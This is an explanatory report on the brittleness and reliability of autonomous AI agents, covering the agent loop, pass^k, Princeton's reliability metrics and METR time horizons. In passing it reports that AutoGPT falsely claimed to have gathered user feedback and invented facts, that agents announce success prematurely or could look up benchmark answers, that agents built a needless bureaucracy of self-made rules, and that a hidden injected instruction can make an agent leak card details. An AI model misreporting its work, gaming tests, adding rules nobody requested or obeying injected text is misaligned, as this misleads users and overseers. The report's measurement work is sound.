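# How autonomous AI agents fail on unusual inputs, unclear goals and limited budgets

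## What is an autonomous AI agent, and what does it mean to call one brittle?

An autonomous AI agent is a program that pursues a goal over many steps with little or no human direction. It is built around a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, which takes in text and produces text. Unlike a chatbot, which waits for a new message after each reply, an agent can act between messages. The software around the model lets it search the web, run code, send email or buy things, and feeds the result of each action back to the model, which then picks the next one. People use agents to write software, answer customers and manage data, and the best agents can work for days. But they can also fail because of something small, such as a date in an unexpected format or a detail the user forgot to mention. An agent is brittle if it is good at a task but still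 fails in this way.

### The agent loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, by OpenAI engineer Bolin (2026), describes the cycle that drives Codex, the company's coding agent. Agents for other jobs run on the same cycle. Suppose a traveller types, "Move my Friday flight home to Saturday morning."

1. The software puts together a prompt, which is the full text that the model will receive. It contains the traveller's request, standing instructions from the developer and a description of each available tool. Here one tool looks up bookings, another searches for flights and another changes a booking.
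2. The model processes the prompt and produces a tool call: a short piece of structured text that names the booking lookup and supplies the traveller's reference number.
3. The software runs the lookup, and the airline's system returns the booking: one passenger, Friday at 18:10, a $60 fee for changes.
4. The software adds the tool call and its result to the end of the prompt and calls the model again. This time the model requests a search for Saturday flights.
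5. The cycle repeats through the search results, the change of booking and the airline's confirmation. At last the model writes a message with no tool call in it, such as "You are now on the 9:40 on Saturday", and the loop stops.

A turn in Codex ends when the model writes a message instead of requesting another tool. This stopping rule doesn't check that the work is complete, so the run ends even if the model announces success before it has changed the flight.

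The model also keeps no memory between calls. Codex resends the history each time, so anything missing from the prompt can't affect the model's decision. If the traveller can't leave home before eight, and neither her request nor the booking includes that constraint, the model can't account for it.

The scaffold, which some developers call a harness, is the software around the model. It runs the loop, supplies the tools and manages the history. Its design affects the result enough that METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, chooses a scaffold for each new model and adjusts it on a small set of practice tasks before the real test (*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*).

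Models read and write text in tokens, each roughly a short word or part of one, and developers pay by the token. The context window is the maximum number of tokens a model can take into account in one call, including both the prompt and the reply. Claude Fable 5.2, a leading model that Anthropic released in November 2026, has a window of one million tokens, according to Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*. When a conversation grows too long, Codex replaces the history with a shorter version, a step developers call compaction.

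A token budget, unlike a context window, caps the tokens that an agent may use on a whole task. The user, the developer or the designer of a test sets it. A run of 50 calls at 20,000 tokens each uses a million tokens, but each call would fill only 2% of a million-token window. An agent can therefore run out of budget with plenty of room left in its context window, and it can also fill the window before it uses up the budget.

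### What brittleness means

An agent is brittle if its performance drops sharply when conditions differ slightly from those under which developers built and tuned it. Those conditions include the usual phrasing, tidy data, and tools that respond as described.

Brittleness depends on how much an agent's success rate drops when its inputs change, not on how high the rate is to begin with. For example, two agents might each attempt 100 flight changes, and then the same 100 with the dates written in another style. If the first agent's successes fall from 90 to 55 and the second's fall from 30 to 28, the first agent is brittle, while the second is bad at changing flights with either date format.

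Researchers at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology (Guangzhou), Tencent and East China Normal University measured such drops in *AgentPerturb* (2026). They altered what agents received during tasks from existing tests and compared success with and without the alterations. They also checked that each alteration preserved the goal and left the task possible. Without this check, a lower score might not indicate brittleness, because a change that makes the task harder lowers a sturdy agent's score too.

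The line between brittleness and lack of ability is harder to draw in practice than the two imaginary agents suggest. *Semantic Content Determines Algorithmic Performance* (2026) points out that when a harmless change of wording makes a model fail, the fault may lie in the central skill under test or in one of the surrounding skills that the question requires. Suppose an agent picks the wrong flight once the airline lists times as "9:40 PM" instead of "21:40". Its comparison of times may be fragile, or it may compare times well but misread the format. The score is the same in both cases, but a developer would fix them differently.

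Psychology offers one explanation of brittleness. *Brittlebench* (2026), a study of how sensitive models are to the phrasing of prompts, draws on research in which deliberate reasoning and explanation helped people find general principles where they might otherwise have relied on brittle heuristics. Such heuristics work only while the surface of the problem stays the same. *Brittlebench* examines whether step-by-step reasoning gives models similar protection, and whether that protection survives when the altered input disrupts the reasoning itself.

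Other parts of an agent besides the model can also be brittle. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of methods for building agents, reports that a comma in a prompt sometimes determines whether an approach works, and that changing how memory is managed or which model is used in the same scaffold may have a large effect. The survey also counts the effect of a new random seed, the number that starts off a model's random choices, as brittleness. It seems more useful to call that inconsistency, because neither the task nor its presentation has changed. Inconsistency can be common. In METR's results on tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours, an agent based on GPT-5, a model from August 2025, succeeded on every attempt at about a third of the tasks, failed on every attempt at another third, and sometimes succeeded and sometimes failed on the rest.

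Brittleness is different from vulnerability to attack. An attacker might hide an instruction in a web page so that an agent reads it and forwards the traveller's card details, whereas a brittle agent can fail just because somebody filled in a form oddly. The two can share a cause. *AgentPerturb* found that agents rarely question altered inputs and often pass corrupted information along unchecked, which an attacker could exploit. But the two problems need different measurements. An attacker looks for the worst possible input, so a single weakness may be enough to compromise the system. For ordinary use, the important measures are how often awkward inputs occur and how much damage they do.

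### AutoGPT and BabyAGI

Agents of this kind first drew wide attention in spring 2023, when two free programs gave open-ended goals to GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. *BabyAGI is taking Silicon Valley by storm. Should we be scared?* (Kahn, 2023) described both a few weeks later. Toran Bruce Richards, who ran a software company in Edinburgh, uploaded AutoGPT on 30 March 2023. Yohei Nakajima, a venture capitalist in Seattle, wrote BabyAGI after watching people use ChatGPT as a "co-founder" for start-ups. His original version made plans but did not carry them out; other developers soon added that ability.

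AutoGPT had GPT-4 write a list of tasks, order them, carry them out and add new ones, using an external text store as memory. The results were poor. In Tom's Hardware's *Auto-GPT and BabyAGI Are AI’s New Hotness, But They Suck Right Now*, Avram Piltch described asking AutoGPT for a three-page website for an invented web design firm, which took about 45 minutes and dozens of steps. He had specified that the firm collected no user data, but the privacy policy listed data that it might collect. The home page praised a team of experienced developers who did not exist. In another session, AutoGPT proposed testing a tutorial on a group of users, and about ten seconds later it reported that it had revised the text based on their feedback.

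BabyAGI had trouble getting past the first item on its own list. Piltch asked for five Windows tutorials. The program kept writing one, replacing the whole list and starting again at number one, sometimes on a topic it had already covered, until he stopped it.

Other users had similar problems. Analytics India Magazine quoted one who had to pay for a loop that AutoGPT got stuck in, and another who said it had completed none of his tasks. In *On AutoGPT*, the blogger thezvi listed distraction, confusion, loops and half-finished work, though he noted that some people found it useful for market research. Every step required a paid call to GPT-4, and Oren Etzioni, a computer scientist whom Kahn interviewed, considered accidental charges the most immediate risk. In the notes that accompanied *Auto-GPT*, the developers called it "just an experiment" and told users to set spending limits.

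Most of these failures came from a lack of ability rather than brittleness. The programs failed at plain requests under good conditions, so they had little performance to lose. Piltch blamed mistakes by the underlying models, which the loop amplified because the agent kept going down the wrong path.

### Agents in late 2026

The 2023 accounts should not be taken as a description of agents now. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that in testing before its release in November, the new model settled two open questions about black holes, fully designed three working electronic devices, and took 30 hours to formalise the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which means rewriting it in a language that a computer can check step by step. The Chinese outlet 新智元 reports in *沃顿教授一句“打磨”，Claude反手给自己写了8.7万词规章* (2026) that an Anthropic engineer gave Fable 5.2 an empty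 folder and asked it to build a prototype operating system. According to the outlet, the model directed more than 1,000 subordinate agents for eight days, and the system started up on a laptop with drivers, file storage and a login screen. BabyAGI's great weakness, losing track of its task after a few steps, is no longer typical either. Anthropic reported that Fable 5, an earlier model from June 2026, stays focused across millions of tokens.

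Much of the strongest evidence of agents' ability comes from clearly stated tasks with checkable answers. METR (2026) judged Mythos 5.2, the same model as Fable 5.2 with fewer restrictions, to be a substantial step above Fable 5.1 "on verifiable tasks". METR designs its test tasks to be self-contained and well specified, and has found that agents do worse on messier ones. Brittleness matters more now than it did in 2023, because when an agent can reliably do a day's work under clean conditions, its performance can drop further under messy ones, and people will trust it with more.

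The remaining weaknesses are also harder to spot. Ethan Mollick, a Wharton School professor who used Fable 5.2 before its release, called it almost an artificial general intelligence. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) added that the areas where it falls well behind people are "no longer about simple errors or hallucinations". In one of his projects, according to 新智元, a group of agents built 328 3D worlds of uneven quality in two days. He then told them to stop making new ones and polish those they had. When he looked into the slow progress some days later, he found that the agents had built an entire bureaucracy, with 87,000 words of rules. Every agent was following the instruction, but it didn't specify when the worlds would be polished enough, and the agents didn't decide that for themselves.

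### Three pressures on one flight change

Unusual inputs, unclear goals and limited budgets can each cause an agent to fail at a task it would otherwise complete. The traveller's request to move her Friday flight is simple enough for any current agent, but any of these three problems could still cause the agent to fail.

Unusual inputs can come from the user, the data or the tools. Suppose the airline's search tool returns a flight's date as 07/03. The traveller is due home on Saturday 7 March, but the agent reads the date as 3 July and reports that there are no seats on Saturday. The search might also time out and return an empty list, which looks the same as a sold-out day. An input can cause trouble even when it looks ordinary to a person. Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan, in *New Paper*, found that most models handled crashed servers and timeouts well but did substantially worse when the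 researchers reworded the same instructions.

The goal is unclear in this case even if every tool works. "Saturday morning" covers both a direct flight at 6:15 and a slower one at 11:30 that costs $140 more. The traveller surely prefers one but didn't say which, so a human travel agent would call her. Piltch made the same complaint about his website in 2023, saying that a person would have come back with questions, whereas AutoGPT made up the missing details. Today's agents can ask questions, but they have to judge when to do so. They need to ask often enough to avoid booking a flight the traveller doesn't want, but not so often that they are hardly worth using.

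A limited budget does the most harm when it runs out partway through a job. Suppose the airline doesn't allow changes to this ticket, so the agent has to cancel the Friday seat and buy a new one. If it reaches its token cap between those two steps, the traveller has no flight and is worse off than if the agent had never started. Softer limits have milder effects. Developers can set Fable 5.2 to a lower effort level, which saves tokens by reducing how much the model thinks. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.2* warns that on long tasks the model sometimes ends its turn before the work is done, either listing what remains or stopping at an ordinary obstacle such as a timeout, and that this happens more often at low and medium effort.

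The pressures can also make each other worse. An ambiguous date leads the agent to run a second and third search, which use up tokens. Because it is then close to its token cap, the agent skips the question it would normally ask about departure times and books the 6:15 for a traveller who cannot leave home before eight.

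## How is an agent's reliability measured, and has it improved?

Most tests of agents produce one main score, the share of tasks completed. Two agents with the same score can still be very different to work with.

Suppose an airline tests two agents on 100 flight changes and runs each change five times. Both succeed in 80% of their attempts. The steady agent completes the same 80 changes every time and always fails the other 20. The erratic agent has an 80% chance of success on each attempt at any change. The chance of completing a randomly chosen change all five times is 0.80 for the steady agent and 0.8⁵, or about 0.33, for the erratic agent.

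The airline can work around the steady agent's failures. If the 20 changes it can't do are all group bookings, for example, staff can send group bookings to a person. The erratic agent's failures have no such pattern, so staff must either check all its work or accept that one customer in five will have a problem. Retrying does help the erratic agent, though. Its chance of succeeding at least once in five attempts is 0.9997, while the steady agent's is still only 0.80. Retries are useful in programming, where a developer can run tests and throw away the bad attempts. They are less useful for flight changes, because a bad attempt may already have cancelled somebody's seat.

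### pass@k and pass^k

Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all k succeed. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) introduced pass^k for work such as customer service, where a company needs the same good result every time. In its test, an agent serves customers of an invented shop or airline. A language model plays the customer, and a program checks whether the company's database ends up in the right state.

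Nobody can observe these chances directly. Researchers run each task n times, count the successes, c, and estimate:

- pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)
- pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a, and it is zero when b is larger than a. The estimate of pass^k is therefore the fraction of groups of k runs in which every run succeeded. With four successes in five runs, six of the ten pairs of runs contain only successes, so pass^2 is 0.6. Every pair contains at least one success, so pass@2 is 1. The researchers then average the results over all tasks.

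Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, show that raising the observed success rate to the power k, which here gives 0.8² = 0.64, overstates pass^k on average. This shortcut in effect counts one lucky run twice, whereas a returning customer gets a new run. Averaging over tasks before taking the power is a worse mistake, because it would give both of the airline's agents 0.33 and hide the difference between them.

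Real agents fall between the two extremes. In June 2024, GPT-4o completed about 61% of the shop tasks in τ-bench on a single try, but its pass^8 was below 25%. If it had been equally likely to succeed at every task, its pass^8 would have been 0.61⁸, or about 2%. So it was quite dependable on some tasks and poor or erratic on others. Agents tested in late 2026 were still inconsistent. In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026), an agent tried each task five times and passed 24 tasks at least once, but only 12 every time. *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026) tested six models on 17 tasks, and the best pass^3 was 78.8%, from Claude Opus 5 in the OpenHands scaffold.

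Small tests like these leave a lot of uncertainty, and repeating each task more times removes only part of it. Milletarì and Kundu of Microsoft give the variance of an average success rate as (v + q/N) / M, where M is the number of tasks, N is the number of runs of each task, v is the variation in true success rates between tasks, and q is the average randomness within a task. More runs reduce q/N but do not change v. In a simulation with 20 tasks and 20 runs of each, the correct standard error (the typical distance between an estimate and the truth) was 0.073. Treating the 400 runs as 400 separate tasks gave 0.025, which would make the result look almost three times as precise as it was.

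Milletarì and Kundu also compared a small open model, Qwen-3.8-27b, before and after extra training by trial and error on business tasks. Its average success rate rose in all five kinds of business tested, for instance from 48% to 62% in banking support, but pass@20 hardly changed. The training seems to have made the model succeed more often at tasks it could already do sometimes, while adding few new ones. Pass@20 alone would not have shown this gain in reliability.

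### Princeton's twelve metrics

pass^k covers repeated attempts under the same conditions. A user also wants an agent to cope with odd phrasing, to know when it might be wrong and to avoid doing serious damage. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, set out to measure all of these together. The group, at Princeton University, looked at how aviation, nuclear power, carmaking and other industries judge dangerous machinery, and found four recurring concerns: consistency, robustness, predictability and safety.

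Engineers in those industries usually define reliability as the probability that a system works without failure for a stated period under stated conditions. Rabanser and colleagues argue that nobody can yet calculate this probability for agents. It is unclear what counts as a failure, because an agent may reach the right outcome by an unsafe route. Agents may also meet web pages, tools and requests that no designer listed in advance. As a first step, they offer twelve measurable behaviours, each scored from 0 to 1, where higher is better.

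| Dimension | Metric | How to calculate it |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | (2p − 1)² for each task, where p is its success rate over repeated runs; then the average over tasks |
| Consistency | Mix of actions | 1 minus the average difference between runs in how often each type of action occurs |
| Consistency | Order of actions | 1 minus the average share of steps that must change to turn one run's sequence into another's |
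| Consistency | Resources | e^(−CV), where CV is the standard deviation of cost, time and so on, divided by the mean |
| Robustness | Faults | Success rate with broken tools ÷ normal success rate, capped at 1 |
| Robustness | Environment | Success rate with changed data formats and tool names ÷ normal success rate, capped at 1 |
| Robustness | Prompt | Success rate with reworded instructions ÷ normal success rate, capped at 1 |
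| Predictability | Calibration | 1 minus the average gap between stated confidence and actual success rate |
| Predictability | Discrimination | Share of success–failure pairs in which the agent was more confident about the success |
| Predictability | Brier score | 1 minus the average of (confidence − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 or 0 |
| Safety | Compliance | Share of tasks in which the agent broke no rule |
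| Safety | Harm severity | 1 minus the average severity of the worst violation, over tasks with a violation |

An agent that always fails a task gets the maximum score for outcome consistency on it, as does one that always succeeds. Rabanser and colleagues chose this scoring to separate reliability from ability. The steady airline agent would score 1 for outcome consistency.

Resource consistency matters to anyone with a budget. If five runs of a task cost $1, $1, $1, $1 and $6, the mean and standard deviation are both $2, so the coefficient of variation (CV) is 1. If cost is the only resource measured, the resource consistency score is e⁻¹, or about 0.37. An agent whose success rate drops from 80% to 72% when a user rewords the instructions has a robustness ratio of 72/80, or 0.90.

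For the three predictability metrics, the agent rates its confidence from 0 to 100 after finishing each task. To measure calibration, the Princeton researchers sort the tasks into ten bands by confidence, according to their *Methodology* page. For each band, they take the gap between average confidence and the actual success rate, giving more weight to bands with more tasks. Discrimination measures how well the agent's confidence ranks successful tasks above failed ones, and a score of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

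An agent can do well on calibration and badly on discrimination. Rabanser and colleagues imagine one agent that always reports 70% confidence and another that reports 95% when it is right and 30% when it is wrong. Suppose both are right 70% of the time. The first agent has perfect calibration (1.00), but its discrimination is 0.50, so its confidence doesn't help a user decide which answers to check. The second has a calibration of only 0.88, because its confidence is slightly too low when it is right and too high when it is wrong. But its discrimination is 1.00, so a user could safely check only its low-confidence answers. The Brier score, which reflects both qualities, is higher for the second, more useful agent, at 0.97 against 0.79.

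The researchers' overall score is the mean of three numbers: the average of the consistency metrics, with the two action metrics counted as one; the average of the robustness metrics; and the Brier score for predictability. They leave safety out because the worst harms are rare and an average would hide them. An agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe the other 1% would still look excellent. The researchers report safety separately, as one minus the product of a violation's probability and its average severity, and recommend treating any decline as a hard limit.

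The equal weights are debatable. A reviewer on PREreview pointed out that a bank would care far more about harm than about steady costs, and asked whether overlapping metrics might count the same quality twice. The overall score also partly depends on accuracy. An agent that reports the same, perfectly calibrated confidence for every task gets a Brier score of 0.84 if it is right 80% of the time and 0.95 if it is right 95% of the time, even though it is no better at spotting its own mistakes in the second case.

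### The correction to outcome consistency

The preprint of the Princeton paper contained a mistake in its formula for outcome consistency, which four readers spotted independently. The formula divided the variance of a task's results by p(1 − p), the largest variance possible at success rate p, and subtracted the result from 1. But the researchers used the sample variance, which divides by one less than the number of runs.

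With four successes in five runs, p is 0.8. The squared distances from 0.8 add up to 0.8, and dividing by four gives a variance of 0.2. The largest possible variance is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. The ratio is 1.25, so the score is 1 − 1.25 = −0.25, which the software raised to 0. Any other mixed result from five runs also gives a ratio of 1.25. The old metric therefore gave 1 to tasks where every run had the same result and 0 to all the rest.

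The new formula, (2p − 1)², gives 0.36 for four successes in five and 0.04 for three. Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, a public website with the group's latest scores, explains the change and uses the new formula. Rabanser and colleagues reported outcome consistency of 0.30 to 0.75 in their essay on the preprint, while the corrected scores on the tracker in late November 2026 range from 0.55 to 0.87. Not all of that difference comes from the formula, since the group also added newer models and repaired its test software.

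The new formula uses only the results of the observed runs, so its scores are too high on average when there are few runs. An agent with a 50% chance of success on each run should score 0, but over five runs it will sometimes get four or five matching results by luck, and its average score is 0.20. Scores from studies with different numbers of runs therefore aren't directly comparable.

### What the Princeton study found

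Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026. They used two benchmarks, or standard sets of tasks. The 165 tasks from GAIA are general assistant tasks that involve web browsing, reading files and reasoning over several steps. The 26 tasks from τ-bench are airline tasks; the group dropped another 24 in which earlier researchers had found errors.

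Each agent attempted every task five times. GPT-4o wrote five rewordings of each instruction in the style of a hurried user, such as "population of capital of the country w/ eiffel tower? (most recent census)". In other runs, the researchers renamed data fields and changed date and time formats. They also injected faults into tool calls with a probability of 0.2, mostly timeouts, server errors and "too many requests" errors.

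Over the roughly 24 months the models span, accuracy rose steadily, but overall reliability rose only a little. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA, where GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, both from April 2026, were no more reliable than their predecessors. Princeton's *Agent* page for GPT-5.5 lists 62.8% accuracy and 0.79 reliability on one benchmark, and 79.5% accuracy and 0.89 reliability on the other.

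Across all 15 agents, accuracy on the tracker ranges from 16.7% to 80.0% and reliability from 0.69 to 0.87. The agent with 16.7% accuracy scores 0.80 for outcome consistency because it fails consistently, and 0.92 for robustness because its accuracy can't fall much further. If a very weak agent already gets 0.69, the reliability score has much less room to rise than accuracy does. Plotting the two side by side therefore exaggerates the gap between them, and the individual metrics are a better guide.

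Agents are still inconsistent from one run to the next. They usually chose a similar mix of actions each time but carried them out in a different order. Token use and cost varied a lot, especially on GAIA. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models can solve a problem in more ways, so their runs vary more.

In the robustness tests, 12 of the 15 agents kept at least 95% of their normal success rate when tools failed, but rewording the instructions cut success by up to 24%, depending on the agent. Rewording did more harm on GAIA than on τ-bench. An airline agent on τ-bench has few actions to choose from, so it often makes the same booking despite a slight misreading, while an agent searching the open web for GAIA can end up on an entirely different search.

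Agents may have done well with broken tools because the test was mild. In the pseudocode that Rabanser and colleagues publish, the test software retries each failed call up to three times, with a 30%, then 50%, then 70% chance of recovery. If the software ran that way, all three retries would fail in only about 10% of cases, and the agent would see an error on about 2% of its calls instead of 20%. The group also notes that the test covered only some of the disruptions that agents meet in real use.

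Safety improved more clearly. Recent models broke fewer rules on τ-bench, and serious violations were rare. Wrong charges and refunds remained the most common kind of violation. A language model, GPT-4o, judged the violations, which adds some uncertainty to these results.

The study's other limits mostly concern how well its results generalize. Two benchmarks cover a narrow range of what agents do, and 26 tasks is a small number. The researchers used a single scaffold for each benchmark, and neither scaffold was a popular product such as Claude Code or Codex. They also set temperature, which controls the randomness of a model's word choices, to zero wherever they could. Developers often use a higher setting to get better answers, so the study may overestimate how consistent agents are in practice. Some reasoning models don't let users change the temperature, so those ran at their default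 settings. In early runs, agents could also find GAIA's answers in a file or online, but the researchers have since blocked access to both.

### Do agents know when they will fail?

Recent models are much better calibrated than older ones. On the tracker, calibration ranges from 0.36 to 0.93, and most of the agents with high accuracy are near the top of that range. Discrimination, which measures how well an agent's confidence separates its successes from its failures, ranges from 0.54 to 0.75, where 0.50 is guessing. The most accurate agent, at 80.0%, scores 0.54, so although its confidence roughly matches how often it succeeds, it can barely tell which tasks it has just failed.

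Discrimination, meaning how well an agent's confidence separates its successes from its failures, has generally improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models did worse than older ones. It remains low even on τ-bench. Setting aside an agent's least confident results should raise the success rate of the rest if its confidence is informative, but for most models this worked no better than setting aside results at random. Only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 showed any benefit, and it was modest.

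In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) studied the same problem in programming. They had agents based on three models from late 2025 attempt 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a set of difficult repairs to real software. A second agent, built on the same model, then reviewed each repair and estimated the chance it was correct.

The estimates were far too high. GPT-5.2-Codex predicted 73% success and achieved 35%, Gemini 3 Pro predicted 77% and achieved 22%, and Claude Opus 4.5 predicted 61% and achieved 27%. Discrimination was between 0.51 and 0.58, slightly worse than the 0.53 to 0.64 for estimates made before any attempt, even though the agents had less information then. Kaddour and colleagues suspect that reviewing agents give too much weight to a plausible-looking repair and too little to the task's difficulty. With only 100 tasks, though,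 none of these differences in discrimination is statistically significant.

They also asked the agents for confidence estimates partway through the work. The estimates from GPT-5.2-Codex and Claude Opus 4.5 usually fell as the work went on, but by about as much on runs that would succeed as on runs that would fail. A user who stopped the agent whenever its confidence fell would have ended runs that were going to succeed as well as runs that were going to fail.

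Telling the reviewer to look for bugs before giving an estimate reduced the average gap between confidence and success from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT-5.2-Codex and from 0.37 to 0.24 for Claude Opus 4.5, but each review cost a little over twice as much. For GPT-5.2-Codex, the instruction lowered all the estimates by about the same amount, so a developer could get a better result at no extra cost by subtracting a correction from the original estimates. With Claude and Gemini, confidence fell more on bad repairs than on good ones, which suggests that the search found real bugs, though the sample is too small to be sure.

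Even a good discrimination score can mislead, because it can reflect either of two abilities. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) tested them separately in small, older models doing household chores in a text-based game. The 7-billion-parameter model scored 0.88 at telling tasks it tended to pass from tasks it tended to fail, but only 0.65 at telling good runs from bad runs of the same task. Counting the steps taken so far gave 0.75. An airline could use the first ability to decide which requests to give the agent, but it would need the second to catch the erratic agent's one bad run in five.

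### Agents released since May 2026

The tracker does not yet cover the latest models. The group says it has not tested Claude Opus 4.8, and its list also lacks GPT-6.2 Astra, Gemini 4 and Claude Fable 5.2, so its finding of small gains applies only through May 2026.

Google DeepMind has tested several of the missing models on easier material. For *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) wrote 544 short questions that most people can answer, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. They kept only questions that at least one model from a panel released earlier in the year had got wrong. The questions come in families of four that share their logic but differ in names, order or layout. The models answered in a single turn without tools, so the test measures the consistency of the model inside an agent rather than that of the whole agent.

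| Model | pass@1 | pass@4 | pass^4 | All 16 attempts at a family |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.9% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 97.0% | 93.8% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 95.3% | 91.5% | 73.7% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 85.7% | 89.9% | 80.7% | 49.7% |

Kelly and colleagues emphasize the last column, where a model has to answer all four questions in a family correctly four times each. Even a small error rate per question makes a model much more likely to fail the family. Claude Opus 5.5 trails GPT-6.2 Astra by under 7 points on a single try, but by 29 points when scored on a whole family.

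The middle columns are more encouraging. For GPT-6.2 Astra, pass@4 and pass^4 differ by only 0.4 points. Much like the steady airline agent, it gets nearly every question right on all four attempts and a few wrong on all four. The gap was 9 points for Claude Fable 5.1 and is 4 for its successor. People aren't perfectly reliable on this material either. A single person answered 91% of the original questions correctly, and all four people who tried a question got it right only 63% of the time.

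Studies with longer tasks also find progress. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) examined tasks that models could solve at least some of the time, in fields including programming, mathematics and computer security. Newer models solved them more often across repeated runs on every benchmark except HealthBench, a set of medical conversations. *Free to Look, Free to Reason* (2026) compared OpenAI's Luna with the stronger Sol at finding the causes of software failures, with three attempts per case. The share of cases solved at least once was only 2 to 7 percentage points higher with Sol, but the share solved on only some attempts fell from 32–36% to 7–8%, so Sol's improvement was mostly in consistency.

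These results conflict less with Princeton's than they first appear to. Most of them measure whether an agent can repeat a success, which is one of Princeton's twelve metrics. The best agents on the tracker also do well on that metric, with outcome consistency above 0.8. Agents have clearly become better at repeating a success, but there is much less evidence that they have become better at recognizing which of their own results are wrong. Nobody has yet run the full Princeton tests on the models people now use.

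### Is reliability just capability?

Measuring reliability separately may be unnecessary if stronger models are also more consistent. An agent that completed every task would be perfectly consistent, and it would also be perfectly calibrated if it reported 100% confidence each time.

Rabanser and colleagues accept this for a perfect agent but argue that it matters little in practice. Agents are still well short of perfect on realistic tasks, and researchers keep writing harder tasks as agents improve. Two agents with the same accuracy below 100% can fail in very different ways, as the airline's two agents do. Accuracy on a benchmark's original wording also doesn't show whether an agent would fail if the tasks were reworded.

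However, the objection has some force even when accuracy is below 100%. An agent that succeeds in 80% of its attempts can have an outcome consistency as low as 0.36, while at 98% the lowest possible score is 0.92. As accuracy rises, there is less room to be inconsistent, and the studies of newer models suggest that this is happening.

How reliable an agent needs to be depends on how many failures its user can tolerate. An airline that handles 10,000 flight changes a month would have 200 failures at 98% accuracy, 10 at 99.9%, and about one every ten months at 99.999%. In their essay, Rabanser and colleagues put the threshold for unsupervised high-stakes work between 99.9% and 99.999%. They argue that the unpredictability of failures would stop mattering only at that level, and they doubt that agents based on language models are on course to reach it. They expect each tenfold cut in unreliability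 to be about as hard as the one before, so going from 99% to 99.9% would take as much work as going from 90% to 99%. They acknowledge, however, that extending the current trend in a straight line would bring agents to full reliability in about three years.

An agent can be much less reliable and still be useful when a person reviews its work. A programmer who reads every suggestion can put up with an agent that is wrong one time in ten, and someone looking for story ideas may not want the same answer twice.

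## Why do agents fail more often on longer tasks?

An agent that almost always finishes a ten-minute job may fail half the time on a ten-hour one. A longer job gives it more chances to go wrong, but longer jobs also tend to be harder in other ways, and it is difficult to separate the two effects. Most of the evidence comes from METR's time horizon, which measures an agent's ability by the length of task it can complete.

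### How METR measures a time horizon

METR measures a task's length by how long people take to do it. It pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to do each task as quickly as they can, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If one person needs two hours and another needs eight, the task's length is √(2 × 8) = 4 hours. If nobody has produced a usable time, an expert estimates one. Estimates are most common for the longest tasks. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) introduced a set of 228 tasks. Of the 31 that take eight hours or more, METR had timed people on only five.

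The agent then makes six separate runs at each task, within a limit on time and tokens. A program marks each run as a success or a failure, and reviewers check suspicious successes for cheating. Finally, METR fits a logistic curve, which slopes down from near-certain success on very short tasks to near-certain failure on very long ones:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the chance of success and t is the task's length in human time. The other two numbers come from the fit. At t = h the chance is exactly one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. The slope β controls how quickly success falls away as tasks get longer. Turning the formula round gives the horizon for any success rate:

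p-horizon = h(1/p − 1)^(1/β)

A two-hour horizon means that the agent has an even chance of completing tasks that take a person two hours. It isn't a limit on how long the agent can work before it breaks down, and the agent usually finishes those tasks several times faster than the person does. The two hours are closer to what a new hire would need than what an experienced employee would, because METR's contractors come to each task without knowing the project. METR counts a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, not as a single thousand-hour task.

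### Why the 80% horizon is so much shorter

Putting p = 0.8 into the formula gives an 80% horizon of h × (1/4)^(1/β). With a slope of 1, that is a quarter of the 50% horizon, and with a shallower slope it is less. GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes when METR first tested it in August 2025, but an 80% horizon of 25 minutes, according to a forum post by tdo (2025), *tdko's Shortform*. Those two figures imply a slope of about 0.81. GPT-5's success rate fell this gradually with task length because it failed some short tasks and solved some long ones.

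GPT-5 succeeds about half the time on tasks near its time horizon of roughly two hours, but its results varied from run to run on only about a third of them. It always solved or always failed the others. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) found the same pattern when they reanalysed METR's results for 26 models in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*. If each run were an independent draw from the fitted success curve, a model's runs on a task would have all succeeded or all failed in about 60% of cases. The actual figure was 83%.

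So the success rate falls as tasks get longer partly because the agent can't do a growing share of them, and running it again on those won't help. But some agents are inconsistent on the longest tasks they can do. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, looked at 19 software tasks of more than eight hours. Claude Opus 4.6, a model from February 2026, solved 14 of them at least some of the time but only four reliably. On the ten it solved only sometimes, a second attempt might well have succeeded after a failed first one.

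METR publishes no 99% horizon, although businesses would want that figure most. Measuring it would require many more tasks, all very short, and such tasks are hard to design and hard to time people on. A few faulty tasks would also heavily affect the result. If a scoring bug makes 2% of the tasks impossible to pass, no agent can reach 99%. METR expects horizons at high success rates to grow at about the same pace as those at lower rates, because the 50% and 80% trends are very similar.

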